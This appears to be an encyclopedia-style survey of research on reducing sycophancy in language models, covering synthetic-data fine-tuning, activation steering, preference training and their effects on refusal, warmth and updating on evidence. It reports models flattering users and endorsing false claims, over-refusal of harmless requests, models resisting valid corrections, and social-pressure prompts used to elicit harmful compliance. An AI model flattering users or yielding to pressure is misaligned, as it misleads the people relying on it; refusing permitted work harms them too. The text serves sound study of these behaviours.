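# Side effects of reducing sycophancy in language models

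## Sycophancy, how it is reduced, and what counts as a side effect

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's habit of agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or merits support. Language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them on a very large amount of text to learn how to continue it, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviors count as sycophancy.

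Developers and researchers can reduce sycophancy in several ways, but it is unclear what else changes when they do. A model that is less inclined to please users might also refuse more requests, sound colder, or keep a wrong answer after a user has rightly corrected it. Whether this happens depends on whether sycophancy is a separable factor, meaning a trait that developers can change without predictably changing the model's other traits, or part of a wider disposition to accommodate the user.

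### Agreement, praise and emotional validation

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. In its example, a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 = 5. Repeating the false equation is sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses a user's false claim although it gives the right answer to a neutral question. Calling the user "brilliant" is sycophantic praise, which is exaggerated praise of the user or the user's work, whether or not the user is right. Either can occur without the other, since a model can correct the arithmetic and still call the user brilliant, or repeat the error without praising the user.

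A model that repeats a user's wrong answer to a subtraction problem is not being sycophantic if it cannot subtract. Researchers therefore often ask the model each question without any opinion attached, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.

Emotional validation can also be sycophantic. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish it from praise by whether the reply evaluates the user. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling without judging it, while "That is a brilliant insight" judges the user's reasoning. Validation becomes sycophantic when the model endorses a reaction that the situation does not warrant, for example by telling a user that a week of fury over a late email is entirely justified. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that covers all these forms. A reply is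 sycophantic if it shifts toward a cue from the user and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth, empathy and agreement do not meet that test on their own.

These distinctions affect measured results. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests how models respond to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for social validation and framing in advice. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 deal with giving in to a user's factual errors, 12 with open praise and 11 with open endorsement of emotions, so most of what we know about side effects concerns agreement.

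### Why training on approval encourages it

Many assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training pushes the assistant toward replies that the reward model scores highly. If people like being told they are right, the reward model partly learns that preference. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 participants across two experiments rated sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic advice and placed more trust in the model that gave it.

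Training can then amplify a small bias toward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized case in which training multiplies the probability of each reply *y* to a prompt *x* by e^(β·r(x, y)), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more likely exactly when the average multiplier is larger for agreeing replies than for correcting ones.

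The size of the initial tilt toward agreement is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three sets of human comparisons by taking the share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracting the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such data could still teach a model a broad link between agreeing and being rewarded. If it does, the model learns something broader than flattery, and undoing that could change other behavior too.

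### Four ways of reducing it

The oldest of the four methods is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Each example combines a question that has a known answer with a randomly chosen user opinion, and the target response is always the correct answer. Because the opinions are random, following them doesn't help the model predict the answer. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes this as decorrelating the user's stance from correctness. One risk is that the model learns to ignore what users tell it altogether.

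Activation steering leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) alone and intervenes while the model writes its reply. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes that list:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token position. The steering vector *v* is a list of the same length whose direction is associated with some behavior. The number α sets the strength and sign of the change, and *h′* is the resulting list, which the rest of the model uses. If *v* points toward sycophancy, a positive α should produce more of it and a negative α less. For example, with only two numbers per token, *h* = (3, 1), *v* = (2, 0) and α = −1 give *h′* = (1, 1). Real models use thousands of numbers per token. A common way to find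 *v* is to take the average activations over replies that show the behavior and subtract the average over replies that do not.

Preventative steering uses the same kind of vector during fine-tuning. The researcher adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait while the model trains, then removes it afterwards. If the fine-tuning examples contain a lot of flattery, adding the sycophancy vector already moves the model towards reproducing them, so training needs to change the weights less. Once the vector is removed, the model should be less sycophantic than it would be after ordinary fine-tuning. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) stresses that this is a prediction to test, since the mathematics of training doesn't guarantee it.

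Finally, a developer can try to reduce sycophancy as one of many changes made in training a new release. OpenAI, for instance, reported doing this with GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025. This is the kind of intervention that reaches the public, but outsiders can seldom trace a difference in behavior to one cause because so much changes between releases.

### The behaviors that might change

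In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé evaluate interventions on a model by whether unrelated abilities remain intact, whether closely related behaviors remain intact, and whether those related behaviors still hold under attack. Their experiments target the refusal of harmless requests rather than sycophancy, but they show why behavior under attack needs its own test. With one standard steering method, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on plain harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93. When the same requests came with a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27.

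Refusal means declining a request, and *direct refusal* means declining a plainly stated harmful one. Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and count the share that it declines, usually with another model as the grader. Three collections are in common use:

- HarmBench is a standardized set of harmful requests for comparing attacks on models and defenses against them.
- SORRY-Bench spreads its unsafe requests over many narrow topics, so that a gap in one of them shows up.
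- StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing the harmful help is, so that an empty "yes" earns little.

The grading rule matters as much as the list. Wang and colleagues count a reply as compliance if it contains any usable harmful help, even with a warning.

*Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play (Goyal and Daumé's example). XSTest measures it with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside questions that are unsafe. Over-refusal and direct refusal should be interpreted together, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score for direct refusal.

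In *refusal under pressure*, the user adds praise, trust or disappointment to a harmful request as a reason to comply. Wang and colleagues took 296 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and attached one of four fixed endings to each. In one ending, the user told the model that it was the only assistant who really understood them. In another, the user warned it not to disappoint them. All four endings also included a demand for a direct answer, so the test mixes social pressure with a plain instruction not to refuse.

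*Warmth* is how friendly, caring and empathetic a reply reads, and *bluntness* is stating disagreement or criticism with little softening. People or a grading model rate both, usually on a numerical scale. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues did not reliably count a comforting tone or softened feedback as sycophancy, but a grader might. Such a grader will score a colder reply as less sycophantic, so the loss of warmth will be counted as a reduction in sycophancy instead of as a side effect.

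*Helpfulness*, how well a reply serves what the user is trying to do, has a similar problem. It is usually measured by ratings or by choices between two replies, and people tend to rate sycophantic replies higher. A drop in rated helpfulness may therefore reflect only the loss of flattery. Checks on the task itself, such as whether the code runs, avoid this problem.

*Updating on evidence* means replacing a wrong answer with the right one after seeing relevant evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures this over two turns. In one example, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and the model should switch to Bruch. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after seeing such evidence. The paper also reports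 the share of initially right answers that the model abandons when the user suggests a wrong answer without evidence and asks whether the model is sure. A good intervention lowers the rate of abandoned right answers without changing the updating rate. If both rates fall, the model has probably been over-corrected, meaning that it resists the user even when the user is right.

*General ability* covers knowledge, reasoning and fluent writing. The standard test of knowledge is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level.

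### Three hypotheses

One view is that a single tendency to please the user drives flattery, false agreement, warmth and compliance. If so, an intervention that reduces sycophancy should also make the model refuse more often, especially under social pressure, and make it less warm and less likely to accept corrections. Wang and colleagues started from a version of this idea, that some harmful compliance may come from accommodating the user too much.

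The opposite view is that sycophancy is a separable factor. Reducing it may still shift other behaviors slightly in some models, but the shifts should have no consistent direction and should be no larger than those from an unrelated change of the same size.

Sycophancy may instead be several things under one name, in which case the side effects depend on which of them the intervention changes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score can fail for different reasons and need different fixes, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest that agreement and praise are separate inside a model. We can't tell from this hypothesis alone which side effect goes with which form, so the entries in the last column below are plausible examples.

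| When sycophancy falls | One eagerness to please | Separable factor | Several things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal and over-refusal | Rise | No predictable change | Depends on the form |
| Refusal under pressure | Rises most | No predictable change | Rises if the intervention weakens the response to social cues |
| Warmth | Falls | No predictable change | Falls if the target is praise or emotional validation |
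| Bluntness | Rises | No predictable change | Rises if the target is praise or emotional validation |
| Updating on evidence | Falls | No predictable change | Falls if the target is agreement |

If an intervention reduces false agreement without changing warmth, sycophancy could still be either one separable factor or several different things. Distinguishing between these views requires at least two interventions on different forms of sycophancy, preferably in the same model.

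A fall in how often a model updates its answers is also ambiguous. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models follow a user's false claim largely because they revise their answers in response to any claim in their context, whoever makes it. Models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim moved their answers by a similar amount in both cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion far less often (27% against 98%). So a less sycophantic model can also accept fewer corrections without a general eagerness to please explaining both changes. To support the view that a single disposition is responsible, the evidence would also have to show more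 refusals and less warmth.

### What a fair comparison needs

Fine-tuning changes a model whatever the examples contain, so a model with anti-sycophancy training should be compared with a copy that went through the same training without the intervention. Comparing it only with the original model attributes every effect of the extra training to the intervention. In preventative steering, the comparison copy is trained on the same examples with the same settings but without the vector. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) trained two models against sycophancy on preferences between replies and used a sham version of that training as a control.

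Researchers also have to check that replies are still coherent. Steering a model's activations strongly can make it repeat one phrase, which stops it from flattering users. The effect on the refusal rate depends on the scoring. A scorer that looks for phrases like "I cannot" will count the gibberish as compliance, while one that looks for harmful content will count it as safe. Wang and colleagues put repetitive and unclear replies in separate categories but kept them in the total. For their main comparisons, they excluded versions of a model in which such replies exceeded 4.5%.

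Steering also needs a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector to show how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. The random vector must shift the model's activations by the same distance, and testing several is better than testing one. In a hypothetical example, a researcher sends 200 harmful requests to a model before and after steering it against sycophancy, then repeats the test with three random vectors.

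| Condition (invented numbers) | Refused, out of 200 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 140 | 70% |
| Steered against sycophancy | 158 | 79% |
| Random vectors of the same length (155, 158 and 161) | 158 on average | 79% |

The model refused 9 percentage points more often when steered against sycophancy, but the control in the last row shows the same increase when its activations were pushed by the same amount in a random direction. The researcher should measure sycophancy in the random runs too. If it did not change, the extra refusals have nothing to do with sycophancy. If it fell, lower sycophancy might still be causing the extra refusals, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from an effect of pushing the activations in any direction.

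## Fine-tuning on synthetic disagreement data in Flan-PaLM

The idea of fine-tuning a model on artificial examples to reduce sycophancy goes back to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The Google DeepMind team applied it to Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (8B, 62B and 540B) and to a second 62B model that Google had trained on more text. Google has long since replaced these models, but *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) still used the method as a baseline, and Anthropic has used its own synthetic data to reduce sycophancy in relationship guidance.

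Flan-PaLM is Google's PaLM after instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions with known answers. Instruction tuning made the models more sycophantic, even though it doesn't reward them for gaining approval. The 8B Flan-PaLM repeated users' opinions 26.0 percentage points more often than the PaLM model it came from. Wei and colleagues suspect that instruction data don't distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions, so the model learns to follow both. If they are right, sycophancy in these models is a by-product of learning to follow instructions, and training them to be less sycophantic could make them worse at following instructions.

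### Building one training example

The raw material is 17 public datasets that pair pieces of text with labels. Some label the sentiment of film reviews, others mark irony or say whether two questions are duplicates. A short program turns each pair into a training example:

1. It makes a claim out of the text and its label. If the label for "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, the true claim is that "this movie is great" *is* positive sentiment, and the false claim is that it *is not*. The program picks one at random.
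2. It invents a professor of linguistics, with a random name, age and pair of universities. In the paper's example he is Daniel Acevedo, aged 69, who teaches at Stanford and has a doctorate from MIT.
3. It decides at random whether the professor agrees with the claim. Acevedo disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment.
4. It asks the model whether it agrees with the claim, and sets the target answer by the dataset's label alone. Here the target is "Agree", whatever Acevedo thinks.

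The two random choices give four equally likely cases.

| Claim about "this movie is great" | Professor | Target answer | Model sides with the professor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree | Yes |
| It is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree | No |
| It is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree | No |
| It is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree | Yes |

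The model should side with the professor half the time, so the examples teach it to ignore the professor's opinion rather than to oppose it.

### The filter, the mixture and the length of training

The model can learn that lesson only if it can judge the claim for itself. If it can't tell whether two sentences are paraphrases, for example, it can't detect any pattern in when the target answer matches the professor's opinion and when it contradicts it. The model may then learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion.

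Wei and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 examples from about 1.7 million possible ones, removed the text about the professor from each, and asked every model the question that remained. If a model answered incorrectly, they removed that example from its training set. The 62B model rejected incorrect sums almost perfectly after training on the filtered data, but behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

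The researchers then mixed five parts of synthetic data with one part of ordinary instruction data so that the models would not forget what they had learned. More synthetic data almost always reduced sycophancy on opinion questions, but leaving out the ordinary data made the models do badly on addition problems.

Training lasted 1,000 steps, each adjusting the weights once after a batch of examples. Flan-PaLM's original instruction tuning had taken up to 60,000. Most of the improvement on sums came within 500 steps, and training beyond 1,000 gradually made the models *more* sycophantic on questions of opinion.

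### Less agreement, except in the smallest model

One test used questions without a correct answer, about politics, philosophy and natural language processing research. Each question began with a short biography that revealed the user's view. After fine-tuning on the synthetic data, every model repeated that view less often. The rate fell by 8.8 points for the 8B model, 4.7 for the standard 62B model and 10.0 for the 62B model trained on more text. The 8B model's drop reversed about a third of the increase caused by instruction tuning.

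The training examples contained no questions of this kind, so the effect carried over to new subjects. It was largest on the language-processing questions, whose wording resembles the training template. When Wei and colleagues removed the biographies, the models showed no strong preference for the users' answers before or after training. The training had therefore changed how the models responded to a user's opinion but left their own stance on the questions largely unchanged.

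The other test consisted of 2,500 absurd sums, such as 18 + 29 = 42104234. Every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them when no opinion was attached. When a supposed professor of mathematics endorsed the sums, the models tended to switch to agreeing. After training, the three larger models rejected close to 100% of the sums whether or not the professor endorsed them, although the synthetic data contained no mathematics.

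The 8B model, by contrast, agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to tell whether the training claims were true. Its accuracy on claims without a user's opinion attached was close to chance, so the filter would mostly have kept claims it had guessed correctly. The model failed in the same way when they trained it without the filter. The training would have looked successful if they had tested only questions of opinion.

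Size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Mytsyk and colleagues applied the same training objective to SmolLM3-3B, a much newer model with 3 billion parameters, using true/false questions it could mostly answer. The share of answers that flipped when a user stated a view fell by 23 points, to 1%. Accuracy on the same questions without a stated view rose by one point. This fits the explanation that a model has to know the answers before it can learn to stop deferring.

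### Effects on general ability

To check whether the fine-tuning harmed other abilities, Wei and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They also gave the original models another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning, with no synthetic data, and ran the same tests. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, across the four models.

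| Test | After training against sycophancy | After more ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | −1.6 to +0.6 | −3.6 to +0.7 |
| Both tests, with written reasoning first | −1.5 to +3.1 | Falls of up to 4.7 |
| MMLU, with no worked examples in the prompt | −1.2 to +0.1 | Falls of up to 1.6 |

Fine-tuning on the synthetic data lowered all four models' scores on MMLU with direct answers, by between 0.3 and 1.6 points. These drops don't show that reducing sycophancy harms performance, because the synthetic data did no more damage than ordinary training. The model that lost 1.6 points lost 3.6 when the extra training was unrelated to sycophancy.

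The other two rows test abilities that the synthetic data might have weakened. Every synthetic example gives only a lettered answer, so training on them could have eroded chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. The examples also include no solved problems to imitate, which is the format of the zero-shot test in the bottom row. Neither ability suffered more than it did under ordinary tuning. The 8B model gained 3.1 points in the middle row, but Wei and colleagues decline to call this an improvement, given how much scores vary anyway.

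Because this control replaces the synthetic examples entirely, it can't separate the effect of the random opinions from the effect of practising on the claims. A closer control would use the same claims with the professors removed.

The filter may also have protected general ability, because the targets left after it removes wrong answers are ones the model already gave without pressure from a user. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) later used the same principle in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models to give the same response with or without a user's suggestion in the prompt. Their method keeps questions that the model gets wrong, which Wei and colleagues' filter discards. It reduced sycophancy without lowering MMLU scores. When the target responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model,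 MMLU scores were lower than with the models' own responses. Fine-tuning against sycophancy can therefore reduce ability, but in this case the loss came from the quality of the target answers.

### What the tests could not detect

Wei and colleagues measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions and ability by counting correct answers. They did not measure refusal, tone or helpfulness in open conversation, so a model that had become colder or started to refuse harmless requests could have produced the same scores. The results therefore show that these models could agree less without losing knowledge or reasoning, but they don't show whether sycophancy is a separable factor or part of a general eagerness to please.

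Wei and colleagues also left out true sums. In early trials the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize a correct sum even when no user had expressed an opinion. They suggest that confirming that 49 + 48 is 97 may be harder than seeing that it is not 2 million.

The omission matters because "disagree" is the right answer to every item in the sum test, and the user is always wrong. A model could get a perfect score by disagreeing with every claim or by opposing whatever the user believes. Running the test without the professor doesn't reveal either habit, because a model that rejects every claim still scores 100%, and a model that opposes users has no user opinion to oppose. *understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this problem "disagreeableness bias" and recommends testing agreement with correct statements as well.

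The balanced training data offer some protection, because a model that always opposed the professor would get half of the training examples wrong. The filter doesn't change this, because it tests each claim with the professor removed.

The training data is less effective at preventing a model from learning to reject every claim. Before filtering, rejecting every claim is also wrong half the time. But if a model recognizes false claims more easily than true ones, as these models did with sums, the filter will remove more true claims than false ones, and "disagree" will be the right answer for most of the remaining examples.

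The results on opinion questions also make it unlikely that the model always opposes the user. Such a model would almost never have repeated the user's view, but the rate of repetition fell by at most 10 points. Wei and colleagues' tests could all have missed a milder bias, such as doubting a claim slightly more because a user believes it.

Not all later researchers have kept this balance. Pandey did, pairing each trivia question with one user who has the right answer and another who has a wrong one, so that the model would not learn to always disagree. Irpan and colleagues trained on prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer and measured sycophancy on prompts in which the user suggests one. They acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

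Experiments that do include correct users or real evidence give more reason for concern. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* that three models with about 7 billion parameters accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions after fine-tuning modelled on Wei and colleagues' method. Ma and colleagues found that comparable fine-tuning often made models more resistant to pressure but less likely to update on evidence.

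## Training models to hold their answers under pushback

When a user objects to an answer, the model may have made a mistake, or the user may just disagree. Holding an answer under pushback is therefore useful only if the model still changes it for good reasons. Ma and colleagues measured both behaviors before and after training, and often found that when a model gave in less, it also corrected itself less. The drop in self-correction ranged from zero to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and the training examples.

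### Measuring yielding and updating

The two-turn test by Ma and colleagues gives two rates, where pressure means that the user suggests a wrong answer without evidence:

- The *yielding rate* is the share of right first answers that the model drops under pressure.
- The *updating rate* is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects after seeing evidence.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it drops 30 of those 60 answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 50%. If it corrects 10 of its 40 mistakes after seeing evidence, its updating rate is 25%.

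The experiment used four datasets and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, PopQA has questions about little-known people, places and works, EX-FEVER has claims to judge as true or false, and AQuA has algebra problems. The evidence was a Wikipedia passage for TruthfulQA and PopQA, a written explanation for EX-FEVER and a worked solution for AQuA.

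Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pushback, Llama-3.2-3B 73.6%, Gemma-3-4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B 17.1%. Their average updating rates were between 54% and 64% when the evidence came as a reference note, and 7 to 15 points lower when the user presented the same text as a personal opinion ("I think ..."). A model that changes its answers mainly to please the user should have updated more often in response to the user's opinion, although "I think" may make the evidence look less certain.

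The main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Each model was trained on one of three sets of pairs. In the anti-pressure set, the preferred reply keeps a right answer when the user objects. In the evidence set, the preferred reply corrects a wrong answer after a reference note. The joint set combines the two.

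In every anti-pressure example, the model starts out right and the user is wrong, so a model could score perfectly by never changing an answer. The Flan-PaLM recipe avoided this shortcut by making the user right half the time.

### Less yielding, with very different side effects

The table shows how anti-pressure training changed Llama-3.1-8B on questions held out from training, in percentage points.

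| Dataset | Yielding rate | Updating rate, reference note | Updating rate, user's opinion | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |

On PopQA, the model kept more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. On EX-FEVER, it became so resistant that it ignored most of the evidence.

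The EX-FEVER result may overstate the damage. The only possible answers are true and false, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The untrained model dropped 91.2% of its right answers under pressure, which suggests that it often switched regardless of what the second message contained. Some of its corrections may have come from this switching, and reducing it would lower the updating rate. Ma and colleagues did not test how often the model switches after an irrelevant note. Still, the failure is serious whatever the cause, because the figures imply that the trained model corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes after reading an explanation of the right answer.

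Anti-pressure training reduced yielding on all four datasets for Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Gemma, but caused a trade-off on three of the four for each model. Ma and colleagues count any fall in either updating rate as a trade-off. In five of the nine trade-offs, at least one rate fell by more than 10 points. In the other four, the largest fall was between 1.2 and 5.2 points. Llama-3.1's 3-point loss on TruthfulQA amounts to about two questions, because the test set has only 120.

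The same training made Qwen3-8B yield more on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Qwen had been the most resistant of the four models before training, so it had less room to improve. The training method also seems to be part of the problem, because supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone reduced Qwen's yielding on three of the four datasets.

### When the gain and the loss cancel out

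A fall of 32.9 points in yielding and a fall of 53.7 points in updating apply to different sets of answers, so comparing the two numbers directly doesn't show whether the user is better off. That depends on how often the model is right at first. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right. If every right answer meets pressure and every wrong answer meets a reference note, the gain and the loss balance when

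**32.9p = 53.7(1 − p)**

which gives *p* = 53.7 / 86.6, or about 62%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 620 correctly at first and 380 incorrectly. Training would save about 204 right answers that the model used to drop and lose about 204 corrections that it used to make. Above 62%, training increases the number of right final answers, and below 62% it reduces it.

Llama-3.1's first-answer accuracy on the EX-FEVER questions used to prepare the training data was 62.6%, almost exactly the break-even point. But the break-even calculation assumes that training doesn't change the first answers, and training lowered their accuracy by 7.1 points. With that loss included, the share of right final answers falls from about 35.4% to 34.8%. This estimate is rough because it combines starting rates from one set of questions with changes measured on another.

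The assumption about when users push back matters more. Users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, and few will paste in a reference note. If users pressured the model on every right answer but presented evidence against only a fifth of the wrong ones, the break-even point would fall to about 25%, and the training would look much better. If right answers were half as likely to meet pressure as wrong answers were to meet evidence, the break-even point would rise to about 77%. The calculation also treats every error as equally costly, which would be a poor assumption in fields such as medicine.

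Even pushback without evidence can improve a model's accuracy, because it prompts the model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four open models multiple-choice questions and then told them their answer seemed wrong, whether or not it was. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, drops a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Pushback therefore raises accuracy when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*).

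In Lee's experiment, the outcome depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU questions and dropped 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and dropped 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that never changed its answer would lose this benefit. Tests that allow only short replies can miss that loss because they leave little self-correction for the training to remove.

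### Training on both kinds of feedback

Anti-pressure examples may teach a model never to change its answer. Adding examples in which it should change might prevent this, and did so for Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER. After training on both kinds of examples, the model's yielding rate was 26.4 points lower than before training, and its two updating rates were 0.9 and 9.7 points higher. It kept most of the benefit of anti-pressure training without the loss of about 50 points in updating.

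Joint training was less successful elsewhere. On AQuA, Llama-3.1's yielding rate rose by 11.1 points, while Llama-3.2's updating rate with a reference note fell by 17.7 points. Training on the evidence set alone raised Llama-3.1's updating rate on AQuA by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding rate by 11.7 points. On PopQA, it improved both behaviors.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the preferred replies, and with activation steering on TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of settings with a trade-off. The first two columns include only settings where the intervention achieved its aim, and the joint column includes every setting.

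| Method | Anti-pressure aim | Evidence aim | Joint aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 7 of 16 |
| SFT | 9 of 13 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 16 |
| Activation steering | 3 of 8 | 5 of 11 | 2 of 12 |

The low counts for steering are less encouraging than they look, because many of the steering settings barely changed either behavior.

Earlier work had found that one-sided training causes over-correction. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions. They explored several possible replies at each turn, preferring those that led to more right answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do both in equal measure.

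Before training, Llama-3.1-70B answered 73.1% of trivia questions correctly, but only 40.1% after a user asked whether it was sure. The version trained only to resist hardly changed its answers, but its accuracy averaged 44% even before the challenge and varied widely between training runs. The balanced version scored about 73% before and after. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the balanced model changed its answer when it assigned a high probability to the proposed alternative and a low one to its own answer. These probabilities give the model some basis for deciding which user to believe, but it will still resist correction when it is confident in a wrong answer.

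Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built the distinction between pressure and evidence into the reward for reinforcement learning. They paired each question with two passages that support opposite conclusions, then added a user who claimed authority and always argued for the same side. One part of the reward measured how closely a reply matched the model's answer to the same passage without the user's pressure. Since that answer changes with the passage, a model can't earn the reward by ignoring the evidence. Another part rewarded the model for adopting the conclusion of the passage that contradicted the user.

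Both behaviors improved in all five models that Mohsin and colleagues trained. On factual questions, for example, Mistral-7B's score for drifting under pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032, and the score for how much its replies differed between opposing passages rose from 0.291 to 0.384. The same language model compared replies in training and in these tests, so part of the gain may reflect learning to score well with that particular model. On a separate sycophancy benchmark, the rate at which models followed a suggested wrong answer fell by up to 17 points, but that benchmark doesn't test whether they follow good evidence.

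### Rejecting correct hints

Users often offer a correction without evidence. Beigi and colleagues collected 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly and added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but said they were unsure. The table shows how often each model accepted the hint.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
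| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| SMART, their proposed remedy | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

They don't report how often the untrained models accepted the hints, so the step-by-step prompt is the nearest comparison. They describe the fine-tuning data as promoting disagreement with incorrect prompts. If that data left out the Flan-PaLM recipe's examples of users who are correct, the result is better evidence about one-sided data than about that recipe.

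Accepting most hints is good only if the model also rejects wrong ones, because the model doesn't know whether the user is right, and an unsure user with no evidence sounds much the same either way. Models given the step-by-step prompt failed this requirement, answering accurately only 4% to 9% of the time when the user's question contained an error. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which step-by-step reasoning had the reverse effect, reducing concessions only by also blocking valid corrections. In both cases, acceptance of right and wrong hints rose or fell together.

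SMART, the method that Beigi and colleagues propose, trains the reasoning that comes before the answer. It begins by building a tree of possible reasoning steps for each question, with more branches where the model is less certain what to write next. Each step then earns a reward for reducing the uncertainty about the right answer:

**reward = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after the step**

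A step that only repeats the user's claim should earn little reward, and one that rules out a wrong answer should earn more. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards and a reward for a correct final answer.

When users challenged correct answers, SMART raised the three models' accuracy from 12–18% to 50–60%, close to their accuracy without a challenge. When the question contained a user's error, Qwen2.5 reached 50.3% accuracy with SMART and 21.6% with anti-sycophancy fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was more sycophantic than the SMART model and also less likely to accept correct hints, so resisting users did not require rejecting as many correct hints as it did.

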